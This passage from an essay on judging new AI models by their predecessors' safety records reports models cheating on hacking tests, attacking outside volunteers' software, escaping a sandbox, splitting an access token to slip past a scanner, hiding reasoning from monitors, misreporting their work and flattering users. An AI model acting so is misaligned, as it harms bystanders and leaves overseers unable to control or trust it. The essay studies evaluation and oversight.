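as long as *c* is larger than α. Suppose the evaluator is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in a thousand uses and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst case is then about 11%. If α is as large as *c*, the worst case is 100%, and the old record gives no support at all. The evaluator needs strong grounds for trusting the old system and separate, equally strong grounds for believing that the replacement is no worse.

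Clean tests of the new system help quickly at first. With the same beliefs, ten of them cut the worst case from 11% to 0.5%, and 1,000 cut it to just over 0.1%. It never falls below 0.1%, or one in a thousand, however many tests the system passes. The evaluator has said that the old system probably fails *at most* once in a thousand uses and that the new one is probably *at least* as good. Both statements would be true if each system failed exactly once in a thousand uses, and no finite number of clean tests can completely rule that out.

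To get below this floor, the evaluator needs some reason to think that the old system's failure rate may be far below one in a thousand. Engineers sometimes argue that a small shutdown program has a real chance of containing no faults. If the evaluator gives the old system a 50% chance of being faultless and keeps the other beliefs, 1,000 clean tests bring the worst case to 0.036%, and more tests keep lowering it. Such a claim seems hard to defend for a large language model, because its developers can't check its behaviour line by line.

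A longer clean record for the old system can even make the evaluator less confident in the new one. Salako and colleagues give the example of a company with the same car in two cities. The company is 90% confident that the car meets a very strict target in each city, and 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous than the first. It wants to show that the car is at least as safe in the second city as the average human driver. Clean miles in the first city raise the company's confidence up to about 460 million miles, and further clean miles lower it.

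There is a reason for this seemingly absurd result. An enormous clean record suggests that the car is exceptionally safe in the first city. The company's 95% confidence leaves a 5% chance that the car is less safe in the second city, and the company hasn't ruled out that this happens precisely when the first city is exceptionally safe. An evaluator of AI models could make the same mistake by assuming that a successor to an unusually well-behaved model will be unusually well behaved too. Salako and colleagues propose looking for evidence about this possibility and then adding a belief that the evidence justifies.

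### Where confidence in an improvement can come from

Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that a new system is no worse than the old one. The strongest comes from adding an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system, because the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed. Fixing known bugs is weaker evidence because a fix sometimes introduces another bug. Using better development methods is evidence about what those methods usually produce, but this particular system may be unusually poor.

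Adding a filter to an AI model without retraining it is fairly similar to adding a safety monitor. A model from a new training run is more like the product of a better method. Its developer may have good reasons to expect an improvement on average, but retraining can also change behaviour unintentionally. An evaluator should probably be less confident in a claim of improvement that depends on retraining than in one that depends on an added filter.

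An unchanged system can still fail in a new setting. Littlewood and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused a guidance component from Ariane 4 because they mistakenly believed the component's new environment would be no more demanding. IEC 61508 guards against this by accepting a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Under that rule, no new AI model could benefit from its predecessors' record. Salako and colleagues consider the rule too harsh, since small changes rarely cause a large loss of reliability.

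A more moderate approach is to discount the old record. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a driverless car that has operated safely in winter and will now operate in summer. In their example, adverse conditions make up 14% of driving situations in winter and 9% in summer, which they use to justify 90% confidence that summer is no worse. A thousand clean winter situations can then replace about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays the same, and they leave changes to the system for future work. A new AI model is a different system, so an evaluator would need a further reason to give its predecessors' record that much weight.

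An earlier model's record also has to be detailed enough to separate different kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can fail by stepping in when there is no danger or by not stepping in when there is. If the log counts failures without separating the two kinds, even a deliberately cautious analysis can make the software look safer than the evidence warrants. AI evaluators have a similar difficulty when a record combines refusals of harmless requests with help for dangerous ones, because two models with four failures each may present very different risks.

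### When no earlier model is similar enough

If no predecessor is similar enough, *m* is close to zero and the evaluator has to rely on evidence about the new model itself. One way to gather more is to release the model in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on driverless cars, in which each stage of deployment depends on a cautious prediction based on the safe operation so far, so the risk stays small while there is little evidence.

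Laplace's method can roughly guide how fast a developer expands a model's use. After *n* uses without a failure, the estimated chance of at least one failure in the next *k* uses is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1). A model with 1,000 failure-free uses therefore has about a 9% chance of failing at least once in the next 100, and about a 50% chance in the next 1,000. Each stage of expansion should therefore involve few uses compared with the number already completed. This approach works for failures that people can notice and survive, but if a single failure would be a catastrophe, the developer needs safeguards that hold even if the model misbehaves.

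The evaluator can also check the evaluation method. Software engineers do this by planting faults in a program and counting how many the testers find. With an AI model, a separate team could train several copies to misbehave under particular conditions, mix them with ordinary copies, and ask the evaluators to identify the altered ones without telling them how many there are. The ordinary copies are needed because an evaluator who flags every model would catch all the altered ones.

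The value of a clean evaluation depends on how often the method catches planted flaws. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the new model has a certain serious flaw, and the method never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 5% if the method catches 80% of planted flaws, but only to about 15% if it catches 30%.

A handful of planted flaws can't establish a high detection rate. An evaluator who finds all of ten planted flaws can be 95% confident only that the method misses fewer than about 26% of similar flaws. Flaws that arise in ordinary training may also be harder to find than planted ones, particularly if nobody has thought of them. The evaluator has to judge whether the two kinds are similar enough, which is the reference class problem applied to flaws instead of models. Failure is easier to interpret, because if the method misses most of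 the planted flaws, a clean result on the new model is very weak evidence that it is safe.

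## How closely have new models matched their predecessors?

Some new AI models behave almost exactly like their predecessors, while others behave very differently on the same test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has found both patterns in successive OpenAI models.

Three successive GPT models cheated at similar rates in AISI's cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of text by breaking into a simulated system within set rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 took shortcuts or broke the rules in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. An evaluator who expected each model to cheat as often as the last would have been wrong by less than 3 percentage points both times. GPT-5.4 did 475 runs, and if GPT-5.5 did about as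 many, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between these two models about a fifth of the time.

The models' abilities changed quickly over the same period. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI pass rates on expert-level hacking tasks of 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. The steady cheating rate is a little surprising given this improvement, because more capable models generally cheated more in an experiment cited by NIST, the American standards agency. For that experiment, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks.

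### Unrequested attacks on outsiders

A different test of OpenAI's models showed a large change. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe how AISI put models into simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The instructions named the parts of the network the model was allowed to attack.

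A model that ran out of permitted options could still try a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that the target relies on. In these challenges, the software belonged to volunteers who had nothing to do with the test. Other AI models simulated the responses to everything the tested model did, so no attack reached a real person or system. AISI also switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block hacking.

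Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never went as far as a supply-chain attack, though AISI ran it on fewer scenarios than the other two models. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. The true rates may be higher, because some runs ended while the model was still trying to create a fake account.

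Astra also asked for permission, which its predecessors, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. In the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most in early testing, Astra asked the operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Evaluators could not have learned from the earlier models' records how a model would handle such a reply.

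The wording of the instructions mattered even more than the choice of model. When AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", attacks in those ten scenarios fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49, a drop of 44 percentage points. The gap between Sol and Astra in the main comparison was 23 points. A small difference in wording between an old test and a new one could therefore hide a real change between two models, or make it look as if there was a change when there wasn't.

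Souly and colleagues say the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. It discussed the possibility of being in a simulation more often than the earlier models did, and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. Some of the increase may come from models getting better at spotting fake surroundings, but nobody knows how much. Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and claimed to have found errors in the simulation that weren't there.

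### Better on one test and worse on another

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the same two models and reaches the opposite verdict. It describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, partly because of a simulation of coding tasks from inside the company. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73, or about one in 1,600 tasks for Astra and one in 740 for Sol. If the models were equally likely to be flagged, a gap that large would appear by chance less than once in a thousand times.

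Both results can be correct. Most of the coding tasks were presumably routine, while AISI wrote its scenarios to resemble situations in which models had already misbehaved. Astra seems to behave better than Sol in ordinary work and worse when it is stuck on a hacking challenge. Which model misbehaves more often overall depends on how common each situation is. Astra would do worse overall only if more than about one task in 320 resembled AISI's challenges, assuming both sets of figures are accurate and every flag or attack counts as one failure. But a supply-chain attack could do far more damage than a typical flagged action, so Astra could be the more dangerous model even if such tasks were much rarer than that.

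Socket notes that even in the coding simulation, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials such as passwords. A lower total can therefore hide an increase in one kind of misbehaviour.

Fewer flags could also mean that misbehaviour has become harder to detect. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Suppose, with invented figures, that monitors caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's. The true totals would then be nearly the same, at about 91 and 85. OpenAI doesn't report nearly so large a drop in detection, but an evaluator needs to know the detection rate for each model before concluding much from the halving of flags.

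Metagaming, OpenAI's term for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it, also complicates the comparison. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may not behave well elsewhere. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the system card compares the two models' metagaming on only three evaluations. A few days after publication, OpenAI added a caution to the card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

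With Anthropic's models, too, a good result on one test did not carry over to a different one. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rate of the five models in AISI's comparison, at 7.8%. Later, AISI ran a single hacking challenge 122 times with several models and found that some had taken unrequested actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5, a later model in the same line, took 17 of the 19 actions. These are counts of actions, not rates per run, so they don't show exactly how much worse Mythos 5 was than the others.

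### Tests built around one model's failures

A comparison can favour the new model simply because the tests are drawn from the old one's mistakes. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help) using prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. It acknowledges that this makes lower scores for GPT-5.5 and Sol likely.

The effect can be very large. Two equally robust models might each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. If an evaluator keeps only the prompts that the older model failed, the older model will fail all of them and the newer one will fail 10%. The newer model will look ten times better even though it is no more robust. Real models' weaknesses overlap, so the bias would usually be smaller.

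OpenAI made half of the jailbreak prompts with an attacking model it had not used to train Astra. This checks whether Astra has only learned to resist familiar attacks. Astra still has an advantage, though, because the prompts were chosen to beat its predecessors.

The same bias can make a new model look worse when evaluators choose tests based on its own failures. Souly and colleagues picked ten scenarios because Astra had misbehaved in them most often, and comparing it with Sol on those alone would probably have exaggerated the difference. They used the other 90 scenarios to measure behaviour more broadly. To compare the models fairly, an evaluator could write the scenarios before seeing either model's results, or draw equal numbers from each model's failures.

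### Three models that departed from the record

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI had updated the model several times over the previous year without a similar problem. A week after the April update, the company explained that its standard evaluations had looked good before release and that the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users noticed the problem within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

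This update to an existing product shows that a model's behavior can change even when its name doesn't. OpenAI had changed the rewards used in training, in part by adding a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened what was holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a problem found before any public release, in a model that could work by itself for very long periods. When earlier models hit the limits of their sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain them, they would stop and return to the user. The new model often kept looking for a way out.

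In one internal test, OpenAI asked a new model to speed up the training of a small language model and to post the results only on the company's Slack. The task came from a public benchmark whose instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its work to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on posting there, so their harmless record had depended partly on a lack of persistence. The new model was trained for work in which persistence helps.

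In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when it ran the program. Each step might have passed a check that looked at one action at a time, so OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, and the company saw it only because staff were using the model under supervision. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It then recreated some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later reported no further serious evasion of the safeguards.

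GPT-6.1 Astra also did worse than expected, but this time OpenAI's tests revealed it. Less than a month earlier, the company had described GPT-6 Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, which suggested that its models were improving in this respect. Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that the successor behaved more deceptively than GPT-6 Astra in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release.

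Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to stopping early, which OpenAI calls laziness. The company had not yet investigated the cause of the decline. One plausible explanation is that training a model to persist despite obstacles also makes it more willing to bypass restrictions. The long-horizon model also fits that explanation, but two cases are far too few to establish it.

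The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, matched its predecessor much more closely. OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and OpenAI also found it less resistant to jailbreaks, which the company partly corrected.

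The reporting problem resembles one of the faults that led to GPT-6.1 being shelved. An evaluator who knew about that model would have had good reason to test for the problem, whatever rate they expected to find.

Thezvi is less reassured by the similar scores. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. On that view, an equal score is a worse result if the new model recognises more tests.

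### Why capabilities can jump

Experts have also badly underestimated what the next model could do. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

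The network turned out to be somewhat easier than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network also had no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion. AISI's error may therefore have come partly from the test it built, and only partly from underestimating the models.

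Success rates on long tasks tend to jump suddenly because a model has to get every step right. GPT-5.5 completed another AISI simulation, which has 32 steps, in 2 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at each one 90% of the time would complete all 32 about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it would succeed about 19% of the time, close to GPT-5.5's result, and at 99% about 72%. An evaluator who tracked only complete successes would see almost no progress and then a leap, while one who tracked individual steps would see modest progress. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, but the general effect should hold.

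A score can also stop moving because a model has reached the top of the scale. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy, but the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 and the median cost from $429 to $168. Similarly, two models can both score zero even if one is closer to succeeding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains on easy, medium and hard hacking challenges but no successes on the "elite" ones.

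Capabilities usually improve from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 and 6.2 points on two tests of professional work and 9 points on a test of scientific work. The rate of improvement is harder to predict. AISI found that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every few months, that the doubling had become faster, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

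### Predicting a model before testing it

Researchers have developed better ways to predict capabilities than assuming that the next model will match the last. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto use the published benchmark scores of about 100 models, so they don't have to train any themselves. Their method works roughly as follows:

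1. Summarise each model's scores on many benchmarks with a few numbers. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so about three numbers capture most of the differences.
2. Within each model family, find how those numbers rise with the computing power used in training.
3. Using only weaker models, fit an S-shaped curve that relates the numbers to success on the task of interest.
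4. Use the curve to predict stronger models, then compare the predictions with their actual results.

If *S* is a single number for a model's general capability and *E* is its success rate on the task, the curve in the third step is

log(*E* / (1 − *E*)) = α + β*S*

where the older models' results determine α and β. Suppose that two models one unit of capability apart succeed 1% and 5% of the time. A straight line would predict 9% for a model one unit further on, but the curve predicts about 21%. Ruan and colleagues found that this approach predicted stronger models well, including GPT-4's performance as an agent, from results on simpler benchmarks.

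The method needs some successes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely on Zero Energy, so there would have been no trend to extrapolate. An evaluator would have had to use partial progress instead, such as how many of the network's defences each model got past.

A second approach uses older models' answers to individual questions, and combines them with a short test of the new model. Maia Polo and colleagues, in *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), apply a technique from the design of school exams called item response theory. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

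1 / (1 + e^−(*a*θ − *b*))

where *b* reflects how hard the question is and *a* how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Older models' answers provide *a* and *b* for every question. The evaluator then gives the new model a small selection of questions, estimates its θ and predicts its answers to the rest. With 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the average error was about 2 percentage points.

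An error of 2 percentage points is acceptable when predicting an exam score, but serious misbehaviour can be much rarer than wrong answers. Astra's rate of serious flags in OpenAI's coding simulation was about 0.06%, so the same error would be about 30 times the rate itself.

Both approaches also assume that a model with a higher θ is more likely to answer every question correctly, and propensities may not follow this pattern. If a single number described good behaviour in the same way, Astra could not have received half as many flags as Sol in one simulation and attacked outsiders more than four times as often in another. In Li and colleagues' scenarios, the same models broke the rules far more often for a journal submission than for a grant renewal, which suggests that even small details of the situation matter. Using several numbers for behaviour might help, but the evaluator would need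 many models that had all taken the same behavioural tests, and Souly and colleagues' main comparison covers three.

### Checking predictions against past models

An evaluator can back-test a prediction method by going through past models in order of release, predicting each one using only what came before it, and comparing the predictions with what happened. The method with the smallest errors is then the natural choice for the next model.

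AISI's figures allow a very small back-test of three simple prediction rules. The two test cases are GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate and GPT-6 Astra's rate of supply-chain attacks, each of which follows results from two earlier models.

| Rule | Predicted cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol | Predicted attacks, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last model | 11.4% | 6.3% |
| Average of the last two | 12.8% | 3.2% |
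| Continue the change between them | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| **Actual rate** | **12.6%** | **29.2%** |

Taking the average is the best rule for predicting cheating and the worst for predicting attacks. The opposite is true of continuing the trend, though even its prediction for attacks is less than half the true rate. An evaluator who had chosen a rule because it worked for cheating would have been especially wrong about attacks.

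Li and colleagues' scenarios add two pairs of models to AISI's four, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro. Across the six pairs, the assumption that nothing would change was wrong by about 10 points on average, with errors ranging from 1 to 23. The newer model behaved worse in four pairs and better in two. The same assumption was even further off for capabilities, by 19 points on the expert hacking tasks and by 100 on Zero Energy. Evaluators could have reduced the capability errors by expecting a gain, but the direction in which behaviour will change is harder to predict. Six pairs that share several models are very limited evidence, and researchers may be more likely to publish a comparison when the result is striking.

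Back-testing probabilities is better than back-testing single numbers, because a safety decision depends on the chance of a bad surprise. Suppose one forecaster had given a 5% chance that Astra's attack rate would exceed 20%, and another had given a 30% chance. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Since Astra's rate did exceed 20%, the first forecaster would score about 0.90 and the second 0.49, where lower is better. Over many models, the Brier score rewards evaluators who admit how uncertain they are when a predecessor's track record is a poor guide.

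A back-test can easily make prediction look simpler than it was by using tests that didn't exist at the time. AISI designed its supply-chain test after models had attempted such attacks on real targets. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, evaluators had no attack rate from this test to extrapolate, and might not have thought to measure one. A realistic back-test would use only the tests available at the time and record how often a new model failed in a way that none of them covered. Existing tests didn't cover the failures of the GPT-4o update or the long-horizon model, so no formula applied to the old scores would have predicted either.

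The back-test also needs to include shelved models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which came between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and has the detailed results for it. The two released models behaved similarly in most tests, so someone who looks only at public releases might conclude that the record carried over well.

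## What is the analogy-based expectation account?

The analogy-based expectation equilibrium (ABEE) is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people do. It describes people who know only how others behave on average across a group of situations and who expect that average behavior in each one. Philippe Jehiel introduced it in *Analogy-based expectation equilibrium* (2005). Jehiel and Koessler extended it to games in which players have private information in *Revisiting Games of Incomplete Information with Analogy-Based Expectations* (2008). Jehiel gave a single definition that covers both versions in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, a survey for the Econometric Society's 2020 world congress.

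Partial pooling is a method for estimating how much weight an evaluator should give old results. ABEE describes what people do when they know only an average, and how their decisions then change that average. Nobody seems to have published an application of ABEE to AI evaluation, so any implications for evaluators are inferred from a theory about players in games.

### From situations to expectations

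The theory has five parts:

1. **Situations.** A situation specifies who has to act, what type of person everyone is (including what they privately know) and what has happened so far. For an AI evaluator, one situation might be a model doing a task under oversight, and another the same model doing the same task without it.
2. **Analogy classes.** Each person sorts all the situations into classes, with every situation in exactly one class. This division is the person's analogy partition, and different people may have different ones. The situations in a class must offer the same actions, or an average over them would have no clear meaning.
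3. **Averages.** For each class, the person learns how often others have taken each action, counting all the situations in the class together.
4. **Best response.** The person assumes that others follow this average in every situation in the class, and makes whatever choice would be best if that were true.
5. **Consistency.** The averages must be the ones that people's choices actually produce.

Let α be a class and *s* a situation in it. Let P(*s*) be the probability that *s* occurs and σ(*s*) the true probability of some action there, such as misbehaving. The person's expectation for the whole class, β(α), is then

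β(α) = Σ P(*s*)σ(*s*) / Σ P(*s*)

where both sums run over all the situations in α. Each situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of 900 episodes with oversight and in 20% of 100 episodes without it. That makes 29 failures in 1,000 episodes, so an evaluator who puts both situations in one class expects a rate of 2.9% in each. This is about three times too high with oversight and seven times too low without it.

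Common situations therefore shape what people expect in rare ones. Jehiel uses this to explain behaviour in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can only accept or refuse. A self-interested responder would accept a very small share, but proposers in experiments tend to offer more. In ordinary bargaining, people can refuse a stingy offer and make a counter-offer. If such bargaining is much more common than ultimatums, a proposer who puts the two in one class will expect people to refuse stingy ultimatums too, and will offer a more even split even if nobody cares about fairness.

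In this theory, people know which situation they are in but not how others behave in it. Jehiel shows why this matters with two games that occur equally often. With invented payoffs, action A in the first game earns 3 points whatever the other player does, while B earns 4 if the other player chooses A and 1 if the other chooses B. In the second game, A and B swap roles. Suppose both players always choose A in the first game and B in the second. Each knows only that the other chooses A half of the time overall, so each expects B to earn 2.5 points in the first game and sticks with A. But the other player always chooses A in that game, so switching to B would earn 4. Ignorance about the game would not produce this behaviour, because players who couldn't tell the games apart would have to act the same way in both.

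### Why expect the average everywhere?

An average is compatible with many patterns of behaviour. A record of 29 failures in 1,000 episodes would also fit a model that never misbehaves under oversight and misbehaves 29% of the time without it, if 100 of the episodes had no oversight. Jehiel argues that people settle on the simplest theory that fits what they know, which is that behaviour is the same throughout the class. This theory requires only one rate, and people can check that it matches the average without any calculation.

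Economists have also studied players who consider every theory compatible with their information and prepare for the worst one. Jehiel doubts that real people do this, because it requires extreme caution and working out all the compatible theories can be very hard. But he is asking how people behave, and a safety evaluator also has to ask how they should behave. Engineers follow the same principle when they use worst-case methods for nuclear shutdown software. An evaluator who applied it to the 29 failures would not assume that the model is equally safe without oversight.

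### The main results

Jehiel proves that every finite game (one with finitely many stages, actions and types of player) has at least one ABEE. He first makes every player take every action with some tiny probability, so that every class has an average. A standard fixed-point theorem then guarantees some combination of strategies and averages that is mutually consistent. Finally, he lets the tiny probabilities shrink to zero. The equilibrium may require players to choose at random between actions.

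If every class contains only one situation, people's expectations are correct, and ABEE gives the same predictions as trembling-hand equilibrium. This is a stricter form of Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in which each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do. It also requires strategies to make sense when the others occasionally make mistakes. Any difference between ABEE and the standard theory must therefore come from grouping situations together.

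ABEEs are also the steady states of a learning process. Jehiel imagines many groups of people playing the same game, with each person playing once. Newcomers learn the class averages from earlier play, choose the best response and add their own behaviour to the record for the next generation. They need to know their own goals, the structure of the game and how common different types of player are, but not why others act as they do. Behaviour that no longer changes must be an ABEE, but it is not guaranteed to settle, and Jehiel leaves the general question of when it does for future research.

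### An evaluator who drops oversight

Suppose models misbehave in 1% of episodes under oversight and 20% without it. Oversight costs $5 an episode and prevents all the damage from misbehaviour. Without it, each misbehaving episode costs $100. Oversight is therefore worth paying for if models would otherwise misbehave more than 5% of the time. An evaluator who knew both rates would never drop oversight, because an episode without it costs $20 on average.

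Now suppose the evaluator knows only the overall rate and drops oversight whenever that rate is below 5%. Then neither constant oversight nor a complete lack of it can last. If oversight is always on, the overall rate is 1%, so the evaluator drops oversight. If oversight is always off, the rate is 20%, so the evaluator brings it back.

In the steady state, the overall rate is exactly 5%, so oversight and no oversight look equally good. If *q* is the share of episodes without oversight, then

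1% × (1 − *q*) + 20% × *q* = 5%

which gives *q* = 4/19, or about 21%. One evaluator might leave out oversight at random in 21% of episodes, or about a fifth of evaluators might never use it. The average cost is $8.16 an episode, compared with $5 under constant oversight, and models misbehave five times as often.

Changing the numbers shows how little the overall rate reveals:

| Assumptions | Episodes without oversight | Overall rate of misbehaviour |
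|---|---|---|
| Original example | 21% | 5% |
| Models misbehave 40% of the time without oversight | 10% | 5% |
| Models misbehave 0.1% of the time with oversight | 25% | 5% |
| Oversight costs $2.50 | 8% | 2.5% |

The overall misbehaviour rate always ends up at the evaluator's own threshold, however dangerous the models are without oversight. An evaluator who sees a steady rate of 5% each year may think it is a property of the models. Better oversight can also make things worse, because the more misbehaviour it prevents, the safer the models look and the more often the evaluator drops oversight.

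How evaluators use past data affects whether they reach the steady state. If they count all past episodes equally, the share of episodes without oversight gradually settles near 21%. If they look only at the latest batch, they alternate between batches with oversight and batches without it, so half of all episodes have no oversight.

### The two-stage game behind the example

The example is a version of a game that Jehiel analyses. One player chooses between two actions, and a second player sees the choice and responds. The second player responds differently to the two actions, but the first player puts both cases in one class. Jehiel proves that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, the first player cannot always make the same choice in equilibrium, because each choice produces a record that makes the other look better.

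He also calculates how often each action occurs when the second player's response to it is certain. For oversight, this means a model that always behaves well when overseen and always misbehaves otherwise. The share of episodes with oversight is then

*G* / (*G* + *S*)

where *G* is what oversight gains when the model would misbehave, and *S* is what dropping it saves when the model would behave. With the same costs, *G* is $95 and *S* is $5, so the evaluator keeps oversight on in 95% of episodes.

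The result depends on the evaluator's choices changing the weights in the average. If a statistician always gave the two conditions equal weight, the reported rate in the original example would be 10.5%, and the evaluator would keep oversight on permanently. That decision would be right, but partly by luck. If models instead misbehaved 8% of the time without oversight, the equal-weight average would be 4.5%, and the evaluator would permanently drop oversight that was still worthwhile. The statistician therefore needs to report the two rates separately.

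Jehiel mentions a similar equilibrium in a model of employees on probation. The employer knows only the workers' average effort and switches at random between controlling them and leaving them alone. In the oversight example, the AI models respond to oversight but don't try to influence the evaluator's beliefs.

### Blaming the model instead of the situation

The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to explain what people do by their character and to pay too little attention to their circumstances. Ettinger and Jehiel modelled it in 2010 with analogy classes. In Jehiel's account of their work, an observer meets several groups of people in several kinds of interaction and puts all of a group's interactions into one class. The observer therefore expects people from a given group to behave the same way in every kind of interaction.

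An evaluator who keeps a single misbehaviour rate for each model makes the same error. If oversight has always been on, the evaluator attributes the 1% rate to the model being well behaved, although the rate is low largely because of the oversight. An evaluator who pooled equal numbers of journal and grant-renewal runs from Li and colleagues' scenarios would expect misbehaviour in about 36% of runs in each scenario, which is 31 points too low for the journal and 31 points too high for the grant.

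Evaluators could make the opposite mistake by keeping one rate for each situation across all models. They would notice that oversight matters but miss a model that behaves much worse than the others. The better grouping depends on whether behaviour varies more between situations or between models. Situations seem to have mattered more in AISI's tests of attacks on outsiders, where the wording of the instructions made a bigger difference than the choice of model. However, AISI measured the effect of wording only in scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most.

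Analogy classes can represent other errors, such as selection neglect and correlation neglect (treating related things as unrelated). The evaluator in the oversight example knows how often oversight is on and how often models misbehave, but not that the two are related.

### Three reasons for coarse classes

Jehiel gives three reasons why someone might rely on averages over large classes. One is coarse feedback, where somebody else compiles the statistics and passes on only the totals. Auction websites, for example, often publish past bids without describing the bidders. An evaluator would be in this position if a developer reported that its model misbehaved in 2.9% of episodes and gave no breakdown.

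Another is salience, meaning people have the details but notice only some of them. An evaluator might file every incident under the model's name, because the name is the most prominent thing in the log, and never record whether anyone was watching.

People may also combine situations into broader classes to make learning easier, because they then have fewer classes to learn about and more data on each. Suppose only five of a model's 1,000 episodes ran without oversight. Even if the model misbehaves in 20% of such episodes, there is about a one-in-three chance that it behaved well in all five. An evaluator who relied on those five alone could easily be misled, so there is some reason to combine them with the rest.

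The right remedy depends on why the evaluator pools supervised and unsupervised episodes. Separate rates for the two would help an evaluator who has seen only a total, but not one who has the breakdown and ignores it. An evaluator with only five unsupervised episodes needs more of them, preferably from a simulation where misbehaviour can't hurt anyone.

Whoever compiles the statistics may also have an interest in the result. In Jehiel's model of an auction with two bidders, one usually stronger than the other, the seller can earn more by publishing past bids without naming the bidders. The stronger bidder then expects an average rival and bids higher than it would if it knew its rival was weak. Jehiel suggests that regulators may have a role when private interests control such feedback. An AI developer that publishes only an overall misbehaviour rate in effect chooses its evaluators' analogy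 classes.

### How other theories differ

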